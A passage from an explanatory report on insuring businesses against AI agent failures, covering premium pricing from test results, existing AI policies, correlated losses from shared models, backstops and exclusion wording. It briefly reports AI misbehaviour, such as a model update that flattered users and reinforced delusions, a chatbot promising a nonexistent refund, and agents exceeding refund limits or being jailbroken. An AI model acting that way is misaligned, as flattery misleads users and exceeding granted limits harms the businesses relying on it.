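The two figures differ by $833,000 because 3,000 tests leave the agent's failure rate uncertain. An agent that never fails would pass them all, but one that fails once in 1,000 conversations would still have a 5% chance of doing so. The insurer will usually charge something in between. One method is to add to the mean a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which actuaries call the conditional value at risk. For the chain, that average is about $930,000, so an insurer that added 30% of it would charge $446,000 before its own costs.

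More testing narrows the gap quickly. If the agent passed 30,000 tests, all these figures would fall by about 90%, taking the price from $446,000 to about $45,000. At two cents per conversation, the extra 27,000 tests would cost $540, not counting the work of writing and grading them.

A longer test can lower the price even if it finds failures. If the agent fails three of 30,000 tests, the Jeffreys estimate is about $117,000 and the upper bound about $258,000, both lower than after 3,000 tests with no failures. An underwriter who prefers the applicant with no failures may therefore be choosing the one with less evidence.

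When tests find no failures, the price depends heavily on the prior. Another standard prior treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing. It adds one failure to the count instead of half a failure, which doubles the estimate to $333,000. Experience with similar agents is a better basis for the prior. If those agents failed about once in 10,000 conversations, and the insurer gives that experience the weight of 10,000 tests, the chain's 3,000 tests without a failure bring the estimate to about $77,000.

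After a year, the chain's own record would be stronger evidence than all of this. If the chain found 200 wrong refunds in 2 million conversations, the estimate would become $100,000, with an upper bound of about $112,000. But customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so the chain would find the mistakes only by checking refunds. The record would also describe last year's agent, which a new model or returns page may have changed.

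This arithmetic does not work for failures that are rare and severe. If each failure cost $2 million, as dangerous advice about a bookcase might, the upper bound after 3,000 clean tests would be $4 billion a year, which is too high to be credible or useful to an underwriter. A better estimate would start from past claims against furniture shops and the number of customers who ask the agent about fixing furniture to a wall.

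### When the applicant knows more than the insurer

Suppose three retailers expect losses of $100,000, $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and each would pay up to 50% more than its expected loss for insurance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each the average, $267,000. The safest retailer drops out, because the most it would pay is $150,000. The average expected loss of the other two is $350,000, which is more than the second retailer's maximum of $300,000, so that retailer drops out too. The insurer is left with only the riskiest retailer and has to charge it $500,000.

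This is the end result of adverse selection. CSIS traces the theory to work by economists George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in the 1970s, and sees AI cover shrinking for the same reason. Evidence can stop this. If the safest retailer can show 30,000 test results and a year of checked refunds, the insurer can offer it a lower price without trusting its word. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to offer much lower premiums to applicants that allow deeper access.

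The theory assumes that applicants know their own risk, which is only partly true here. The retailer knows whether its staff check refunds, but it may not know how often its rented model invents a store policy. If neither side knows, the insurer faces uncertainty but no disadvantage. Testing can put the insurer at a disadvantage, because a retailer that privately ran 3,000 tests and saw 12 failures could buy cover without disclosing them. The underwriter should therefore ask for the results of every run.

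Moral hazard arises after the policy starts. Suppose an employee who checks refunds costs the retailer $60,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of losses. Without insurance, the retailer keeps this check. If the policy covers those losses in full, the retailer saves $60,000 by dropping it, and the insurer pays $100,000. The retailer may not see this as a risk, since cutting review is often the reason for buying an agent. If the retailer had to bear 70% of each loss, dropping the check would cost it $70,000 to save $60,000, so it would have reason to keep the check. The insurer can also ask for the review records every month.

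### Policies on sale and the evidence behind them

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has sold AI cover under the name aiSure since 2018, starting with a model that detects fraud. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its assessors first examine how the company develops the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data and poor monitoring. They then use historical performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. Hindustan Times reports a coverage limit of up to $50 million.

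One type of AI insurance backs a seller's promise to its customers, another pays a company for losses from its own AI, and a third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination. CSIS explains that for performance cover, the insurer and customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and Munich Re pays if the model does worse. Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million in cover with automatic triggers of this kind, according to The Royal Gazette.

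A trigger like this would suit the chain's refunds, which are too small for ordinary liability claims. If an insurer agreed to pay $500 for every wrong refund beyond 400 a year, the Jeffreys estimate from 3,000 clean tests would imply about a 27% chance of a payment and an expected payment of about $71,000 a year. Both sides would need a reliable count of wrong refunds. Errors are easier to count for a fraud detector, because a bank usually learns later which payments were fraudulent.

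Mosaic's head of AI underwriting says in Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* that the company's underwriters focus on the model and how its outputs are used rather than on the customer's industry. Trout and colleagues partly disagree, since they would charge more for an agent in financial services than for the same agent in retail stock control. The two approaches may differ little in practice, because how an output is used often reveals the industry.

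Armilla, a Canadian firm that chooses risks on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. According to Chaucer, the lead insurer, the policy covers hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), declining performance over time, other departures from expected behaviour, and legal defence. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). Its Lloyd's profile says it bases its underwriting on independent model evaluations and audits. An evaluation at the start is particularly necessary for a policy that covers declining performance, because without one nobody can show that performance has declined.

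According to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*, the two companies also offer a separate AI policy alongside Chaucer's cyber and technology cover. It pays for losses from a model's errors or an agent's actions when no cyber event has occurred. This policy would cover the retailer's wrong refunds, while the cyber policy would cover a ransomware attack on the retailer's order system.

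AIUC's cover for ElevenLabs is based on the certification tests. CSIS reports limits of up to $50 million per policyholder. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive says that systems that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers get cheaper insurance for cars with airbags. ElevenLabs reports that its customers run more than three million agents, over 500 for each of its 5,835 tests. Customers can also get their own agents certified, and ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to a certificate. One customer, whose agent answers property enquiries, took four weeks to get certified.

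Testudo launched its policy for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI in January 2026, according to CSIS. The policy has a claims-made trigger, so coverage depends on when someone brings a claim, which may be long after the AI's mistake. Testudo also compiles data on lawsuits, and by its count the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Such data can show which uses attract lawsuits, but it can't distinguish a careful retailer from a careless one.

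According to CSIS, an addition that the insurer AXA XL made to its cyber policy in 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI but excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS attributes such restrictions to the underwriter's ability to check the training data and validation of a model that the policyholder controls. The furniture retailer would have to look elsewhere for coverage, although most of the evidence about the cost of its mistakes is in its own files.

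### A premium built from test results

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), the report by Trout and colleagues, proposes a general pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The underwriter estimates severity from red-teaming and past incidents, probability from realistic tests, and exposure from actual usage. The system term adjusts the price for the agent's design and safeguards, and the accumulation term adjusts it for failures that could affect many policyholders at once.

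For the chain, $500 × 1/6,000 × 2 million gives about $167,000. If the insurer took off 10% for good safeguards, made no adjustment for retail, added 20% for accumulation and kept 10% of the premium as margin, it would charge $200,000. The report gives no values for these adjustments, so the ones here are invented. As precedents, it cites nuclear insurers, which have varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers, which offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

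The formula has no separate term for the uncertainty that raised the chain's price to $446,000, or for the insurer's running costs. It may also count safeguards twice. A filter that blocks wrong refunds has already lowered the failure rate in the tests, so the insurer should give a further discount only for benefits that the tests missed.

Trout and colleagues expect monitoring to develop in two stages. At first, auditors would examine policyholders in depth every year and repeat the technical tests about every quarter. Later, developers and cloud companies would send data directly to insurers, including the volume of use, the model version, whether filters are on and how often the agent takes high-impact actions. The retailer would then no longer be the only source for several facts in its application. The developer's data still wouldn't show whether an employee had reviewed a refund before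 approving it. Developers would also need their customers' permission to share the data, and a reason to do so.

### Pricing from the agent's own records

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* bases the price on what an agent does in each task. Its method, trace-economic underwriting, works from the trace, a record of the agent's messages and tool calls. The underwriter does not need access to the model's weights, but the deployer has to keep good logs and share them.

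1. Software sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money.
2. Fixed rules score the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The first score multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds no risk.
3. The software combines the average score with the worst scores and converts the result into the probability of a claim.
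4. It multiplies this probability by the payment the insurer would make after the deductible and policy limit, with reductions for doubtful causes and for the share of the loss that the customer keeps.

Suppose the method puts the chance that the retailer's agent causes a $3,000 loss on a sofa return at 2%. The deductible is $1,000, the reduction for doubtful causes is 20%, and the retailer bears 10% of the rest. The expected payment is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $28.80.

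The researchers compared a single price for everyone with a trace-based price on 25,000 simulated tasks by four types of customer. The single price was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, and the trace-based price by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000. In a simulated market, the low-risk customers left and the price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest.

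The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks because it involves no real claims. The researchers calculated the "true" losses with their own rules, and their pricing method uses the same kind of information. A human expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses. They present the results as evidence of which pricing policies work better, not as rates an insurer could charge. The risk score was a weak predictor on 5,000 real records of coding agents, with an AUROC of 0.637, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. A neural network trained on the raw records reached only 0.676.

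The results on prevention are more useful. Accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. The researchers used 1,000 real coding records to simulate stopping an agent for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the check. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection. The researchers also calculated these losses from their own rules.

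Their simulation also suggests that a 30% loading like the one in the chain's example may be too low. With that loading, premiums covered claims and administration only 23.8% of the time. Adding the full average of the worst 5% raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

The method suits agents with a defined job, fixed permissions and a history of comparable tasks, such as the retailer's agent. It doesn't suit an assistant that staff can use for anything, because last month's tasks may have little in common with next month's.

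### What cyber insurers learned

Cyber insurers faced many of the same problems. They sold their first policies in the late 1990s and, according to CSIS, took about 20 years to build a mature market. For much of that time they relied on annual questionnaires. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answered wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty, and that insurers could learn little about the months in between from a yes or no once a year.

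Cyber insurers now also use outside scans, in which software examines a company's internet-facing systems within minutes and without the company's help. They have agreed on some required controls too, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout (2026) sees both changes as progress that AI insurers can copy (*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*).

CSIS is less impressed and cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. CSIS thinks the insurers never gained tools that let them examine their customers' security from the inside. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a scan can find an outdated server but can't show whether staff would notice an intruder.

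There is little evidence on what predicted claims. Trout argues that crude measures such as company size, scale of deployment and industry work well enough to keep cyber insurance profitable overall. These measures don't reward a company for being careful, though a larger user still pays more. Trout and colleagues point to a wide gap in loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims, between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They attribute much of the gap to some insurers selecting customers better and helping them with security.

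Some of the top insurers' advantage must be luck, because ranking insurers by results puts the lucky ones at the top. A German survey offers separate support, with losses at insured companies rising by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

AI insurers can copy the outside scan only in part. One look can be enough to find an outdated server, but a quick scan of 100 messages would show little about how often an agent issues wrong refunds. A single message may still expose some faults, such as an agent revealing an order without asking for a login or issuing a refund above the limit in the application. An insurer could check for these faults automatically every week and use the thousands of test conversations only to measure the failure rate.

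## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer can go bankrupt if all its clients have failures in the same year, even if its underwriter has the correct failure rate for each one. An audit can show how likely the furniture retailer's agent is to cause a claim. The chance that a thousand other agents will cause claims at the same time depends on what they have in common, which no test of a single agent measures.

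### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

The insurer could then pay its claims out of $20 million in more than 99.8% of years.

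Now suppose that all 1,000 rent the same model and suffer the loss only if it fails. Each policyholder still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the expected total is still $10 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it pays $1 billion, which is about 77 years of premiums if it collects $13 million a year. An auditor could examine all 1,000 agents, correctly estimate each one's risk at 1%, and write the same reports in both cases.

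Most portfolios fall between full independence and losses that always occur together. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between two clients' losses, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With n clients, correlation multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) compared with independent losses. The expression under the root is the design effect, which also reduces the value of an auditor's templated tests. For 1,000 clients, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, to about $10 million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it tenfold, to about $32 million. Even if only a tenth of each client's risk comes from the shared model and the rest from its own mistakes, the correlation is about 0.1, and the insurer faces a $1 billion loss once in 1,000 years.

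*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and puts the correlation between agents on one base model near 1, so that a company gets no credit for spreading its risk over many of them. That is about right for an outage but seems too strong for everyday mistakes, because customers ask different questions on different days. If an insurer covered 1,000 shops like the retailer, each with a $1 million limit, dangerous bookcase advice would use up the limit on about 180 policies in a typical year, with little variation. But if a change that reached every shop at once, such as an update, made the advice five times as common, the insurer would pay on about 630 policies, even though every injured customer had a different conversation.

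### What could hit many clients together

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, identifies five ways AI could cause accumulation losses across different lines of insurance. The total is harder to see when losses are spread across lines, because one failure could lead a retailer to claim on its cyber, general liability and professional policies.

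Trout and colleagues identify six sources of losses that strike many policyholders at once, three of which are suppliers that many businesses share. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. A fault in a popular application or tool can affect all its customers. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, for example, that could leak customer records from every agent built on it. The few developers that dominate the AI model market can also change a model for everyone who uses it. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the update a week later after users complained that it reinforced people's delusions.

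Losses can also coincide among clients who share no supplier. One court ruling can widen the liability of every business that uses AI, and unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. A single jailbreak may work on nearly all models. Agents from different companies may trigger harmful reactions in one another, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study these interactions full-time. They note that, so far, researchers have found most of the known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale, and attacks that work on every model have not caused a major loss.

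CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, sorts AI losses by what goes wrong. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes six "event families". An insurer without access to the developer could anticipate some of these events but would learn of others only from the news.

| Event family | Example | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Authors' lawsuit over pirated books used by Anthropic | Lawsuits and new laws, but not what a developer trained on |
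| Output generation failure | Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with invented citations | Common errors, by testing |
| Automated decision failure | Air Canada's chatbot offering a refund that did not exist | Common errors, by testing, and the agent's powers, from the client's settings |
| AI physical perils | A fatal crash on Tesla's Autopilot, with a $243 million verdict | Accidents after they happen |
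| Adversarial exploitation | An attacker's use of AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries | Published attacks, but not those that criminals keep secret |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 | An outage as it happens, but a planned change only if the developer announces it |

The last family has the clearest potential to hit all users of a model at once. According to Laux and colleagues, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had to pull it three days later, the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. It returned on July 1 with new guardrails. A bad update is harder to classify because it would first appear as a run of ordinary wrong answers, which belong to the second and third families.

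### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An insurer could try to protect itself by insuring clients that use models from several developers. Suppose the 1,000 policyholders divide evenly among three models that fail independently, each with a 1% chance per year. The worst plausible loss falls from $1 billion to $333 million, but the chance of a major loss in a given year rises from 1% to about 3%. Three developers dominate the market, so an insurer could hardly spread its risk much further. The protection is also weaker if the models tend to fail together.

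Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

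Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. An insurer whose clients all move to the most accurate models may therefore end up with a less varied portfolio.

Two models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, however, because question writers include wrong answers that look right. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which matters more to an insurer. If one shop's agent wrongly accepts returns after 60 days and another's after 90, the agents disagree, but both errors cost money.

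In a third experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Mistaken human ratings probably account for some of this, since they make both models look wrong in the same direction. The researchers then simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen interviewees at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were no doubt unsuitable. But if the models shared a bias, the same rejected people could sue many employers, and one insurer might cover several of those employers.

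*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions the models might have seen in training made little difference. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is loose because the people answered different questions, and because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

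An insurer can't put these figures into the formula for its portfolio, because they describe models that answer identical questions, while insured agents face different customers. The figures do suggest that mixing model developers gives poor protection against a weakness that most models share. Mixing should work better against outages and bad updates, which usually start at one company. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers already keep a backup model from another provider, but an agent that switches to its backup may be running on a model that nobody audited.

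### What an insurer can find out

The simplest precaution is to ask each client which model and version it uses, through which vendor and cloud company, and with what backup. The insurer can then add up its policy limits for each model. If 600 of the 1,000 clients depend on one developer, a failure there could cost $600 million. Few insurers seem able to calculate this total. The Lloyd's survey that CSIS quotes also found that underwriters collect little data on AI use, and Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same developers, cloud companies or tools.

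Outside scans help only a little. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan can show a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. A client that bought its agent from a vendor may not know which model the agent uses.

An insurer can find dependencies that clients don't know about by giving every client's agent the same questions and comparing the failures. Suppose two agents each fail 30 of 3,000 questions. If their failures were unrelated, they would have an average of 0.3 failed questions in common (3,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). If they have 12 in common, they probably share a weakness, even if the clients bought them from different vendors. Some questions are hard for every agent, so the insurer should compare this overlap with the overlap between agents it knows to be different. On one of the leaderboards, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same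 wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

If every client is tested with the same questions, they can all pass with the same dangerous fault. This could happen, for example, if no question covers fixing furniture to walls.

Only developers know what data their models have in common, which flaws they have found but not yet fixed, and what they plan to change next month. Poisoned text on a popular website could enter several companies' training data without any outsider noticing. An insurer can detect a change to a model by repeating a few prompts every day, but only after all the clients using that model have the new version. One daily check per model is enough, however many clients use it.

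Even with better information, the insurer would not have a reliable value for ρ. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that actuaries have mature methods for modelling losses that occur together, but no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly those losses are linked. According to the paper, the methods can be calibrated only by analogy with events such as cloud outages and faulty software releases.

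### Who would pay for the worst year

Insurers currently sell low limits and exclude large failures at the developer. Low limits on each policy don't bound the total, since 1,000 policies with $1 million limits can still cost $1 billion. An insurer could also cap what it pays all clients for one event. With a $100 million cap, it would survive the failure of the shared model, but each client would get $100,000 towards a $1 million loss. Such a cap makes it possible to sell cover for ordinary mistakes, but leaves policyholders underinsured in the disaster they are least able to absorb.

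Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent, because its specialist insurers rated the risk of incidents accurately in the 1970s despite having little loss data. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to on-site inspections and dedicated engineers. A developers' mutual could inspect training data and planned updates that members would not show an ordinary insurer. It would also benefit from any safety research that helped the whole industry, whereas a single company has little reason to pay for work that protects its rivals.

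But a mutual with only a few members can't spread a very large loss, especially if one jailbreak affects them all. Rivals might also hesitate to let a shared insurer see their secrets. The retailer might gain little, because a mutual pays what its members owe, and developers' standard contracts cap most claims by customers. An injured member of the public would gain more, because those contracts don't bind them.

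Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors buy a bond that pays a high rate of interest, and if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money to the insurer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, which suggests that such capital-market tools could become more important.

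Investors in a catastrophe bond would want to know how likely the disaster is, but nobody has the loss data to tell them. They would also need a trigger that outsiders can verify. A bond could pay if a named model went offline for 48 hours, which anyone can check. It would be much harder to write a bond that paid when a model's advice became more dangerous, though that kind of failure could cost more than an outage.

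Some industry officials want the US government to help cover the largest losses, according to Hindustan Times. The government already does this for terrorism and nuclear accidents, where private insurers could not cover the extreme losses alone. CSIS favours the nuclear model, in which each operator carries some insurance, the whole industry pays for a second layer, and the government covers losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues' version, as CSIS describes it, has about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Under that scheme, the $1 billion failure in the worked example would cost the government nothing. The government would pay only in something like the catastrophe that Trout and colleagues imagine, with about $100 billion in direct damage.

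The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard. Trout and colleagues warn that the terrorism scheme works in practice as a subsidy, and developers who expect a rescue have less reason to prevent disasters. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow as cyber insurance did. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never be triggered and would cost nothing. This overlooks that a guarantee can encourage risk-taking even if it never pays out. CSIS also wants to delay the scheme until there are loss data to calibrate it, which is easier to defend.

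A government scheme would also need a clear definition of the event it covers. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, so it would be clear which one had failed. A defective model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries, and some of those businesses might also have made mistakes of their own. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

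## Policy terms that make up for missing evidence

Insurers must write next year's policies without a government backstop and often without a good audit. An insurer that cannot verify a fact about the retailer's AI agent can exclude the losses that depend on it, cap what it pays for them, make the retailer promise that the fact is true, or monitor the agent during the year. Each option shifts some of the uncertainty to the retailer, which may not know the fact either.

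### Cover that nobody priced

Many policies contain no such terms yet. Suppose the retailer bought its insurance before it had an agent, and a bookcase falls on a customer who followed the agent's advice. The retailer's commercial general liability policy covers accidental injuries to customers and doesn't mention AI, so it would probably cover the injury. If the agent misquotes the returns policy and customers sue over the money, the retailer would claim on its professional liability policy. National Law Review predicts that insurers will argue in such cases that relying on an AI's output is not a professional service.

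Insurers call cover silent when the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent cover as of March 2026, mostly in cyber, general liability, professional liability and directors' and officers' policies. The lead author works for AIUC, which has an interest in the estimate because it sells the dedicated cover that would replace silent cover. Insurance Business reports that some people in the industry think warnings about silent cover are overstated. The share would also be hard to measure, since Trout and colleagues quote a view that insurers "have no data" on their AI exposure. Most of the exposure is probably silent, though, because dedicated policies are new and few.

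Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Leung, Zhang and colleagues add that AI is harder to classify, because it may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed or just part of the background. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly public descriptions, and warn that a policy won't necessarily pay for a threat named on its product page.

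### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language for American insurers. (It is unrelated to the ISO/IEC 42001 standard.) It has published forms that insurers can attach to a general liability policy to exclude claims arising from generative AI.

| Form | What it excludes | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
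| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | No cover for the bookcase claims, or if the agent defames somebody |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Bookcase claims stay covered, defamation does not |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | No products cover if AI-written assembly instructions injure a customer |

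The first form would remove cover for dangerous advice, which accounts for $400,000 of the retailer's expected annual loss of $410,000. None of the three forms changes cover for the wrong refunds, because general liability insurance doesn't pay for a retailer's own overpayments.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code. Trout and colleagues object that this definition puts a program that draws pictures in the same class as an agent that moves money. The exclusion also applies regardless of test results, so a retailer whose agent has completed 30,000 tests without a failure loses the same cover as one that never tested its agent.

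A review cited by Bloomberg Law found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records up to July 31, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The Trades Coverage count also included umbrella and professional liability policies. The figure Bloomberg Law cites may therefore be the number of exclusions in force, not the number filed, and may cover more than general liability.

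Neither number shows how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files one form in 40 states may account for 40 records, and seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings in early 2026, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Insurers often file a form to keep in reserve and attach it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were using them.

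### How far "arising out of" reaches

An exclusion's breadth depends on the few words that connect the claim to AI. Suppose the retailer's AI agent correctly tells a customer how to fix a bookcase to a wall, but the bookcase falls because the retailer sold a cracked bracket. If the policy excludes only claims "for" harm from AI output, the retailer should still be covered. If it excludes claims "arising out of" AI, the insurer need not show that AI was the only cause, according to National Law Review, and could argue that the customer chose that bracket because of the agent. A policy quoted by Haynes Boone excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, which might exclude this claim just because the customer talked to the agent.

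Renting its model may not exempt the retailer from these clauses. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* notes that the ISO exclusions may apply whether a business built the AI tool or got it from somebody else, and that incidental use may be enough to trigger them.

Some exclusions go much further. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed Lloyd's insurers an "absolute" exclusion that removes cover for claims over any use of AI by anyone. One clause excludes claims over promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which is almost exactly what happened in the Air Canada case. Another excludes claims over a business's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. The American insurer Berkley has introduced similar wording for professional and directors' liability.

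Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, which takes the policyholder's side, argues that such clauses may exclude less than they appear to. American courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. If any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend all of it, so it could have to defend an entire suit that blames the cracked bracket as well as the AI. Courts also resist exclusions that cancel out the cover a customer paid for, as an "any use of AI" clause might for a shop that runs its sales, stock and marketing on AI tools. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion in 2026 may also strengthen the argument that its 2023 policy covered AI. But no leading case has tested these arguments on an AI exclusion.

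Trout and colleagues want dedicated AI policies to cover agents but exclude failures of the underlying model, which could affect thousands of policyholders at once. To apply that exclusion, someone has to work out whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the retailer's set-up, and that is often impossible without good logs.

Analysts cited by Big “I” expect insurers to write two types of AI exclusion. One would be blanket, and the other would still cover AI use that the business has disclosed and an auditor can check. The second type would give the retailer a reason to pay for an audit.

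### Caps and the counting of losses

An insurer can also cover a risk but cap what it pays with a sub-limit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. If the retailer's $1 million policy has a sub-limit of $100,000 a year for AI errors, the insurer's expected cost for the bookcase claims falls from about $200,000 a year to at most $20,000. Even if the agent gives dangerous advice five times as often as the audit suggested, the insurer won't pay more than $100,000 a year for its errors. The retailer would have to pay the other $1.9 million of a $2 million claim.

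The amount an insurer pays also depends on whether the policy counts several mistakes as one loss. Suppose an outdated returns page causes 20 wrong refunds of $500 each, and the policy covers refunds with a deductible of $1,000 per loss. If each refund is a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss, it pays $9,000. Combining large claims can instead reduce the payment. With a limit of $1 million per loss and $3 million a year, three $2 million claims cost the insurer $3 million if they are separate losses, but only $1 million if they count as one.

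Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state when a series of losses counts as one event, for example whether similar invented answers that stem from one bad dataset count together. But neither the insurer nor the retailer can see the developer's dataset. Both could more easily apply a rule based on facts they can see, such as grouping losses from the same wrong answer given within 72 hours.

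### Cover for a declared model

Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. The schedule is a list attached to the policy. This restriction protects the insurer from paying for a system it never examined, but it works badly when the developer updates the model without notice.

Suppose the retailer declares its model in March and the developer replaces it in June. If the schedule lists only the model's general product name, the policy covers the new version and the insurer carries an untested risk. If the schedule lists the March version, the retailer has no cover from June, even if the new model is safer, and may not find out until it makes a claim. Renting a dated version reduces the problem, if the developer offers one.

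A better clause would continue the cover for, say, 30 days after the retailer learns of a change, so that it has time to rerun its 2,300 test complaints. The insurer would still carry the risk of changes in very rare failures.

The declared purpose can lead to a coverage dispute even without an update, because customers choose what to ask. If the retailer declares an agent for order tracking, returns and refunds, and a customer asks it how to fix a bookcase to a wall, the insurer can argue that the answer fell outside the declared use. The retailer should therefore declare product advice as well, or instruct the agent to refuse such questions and test whether it does.

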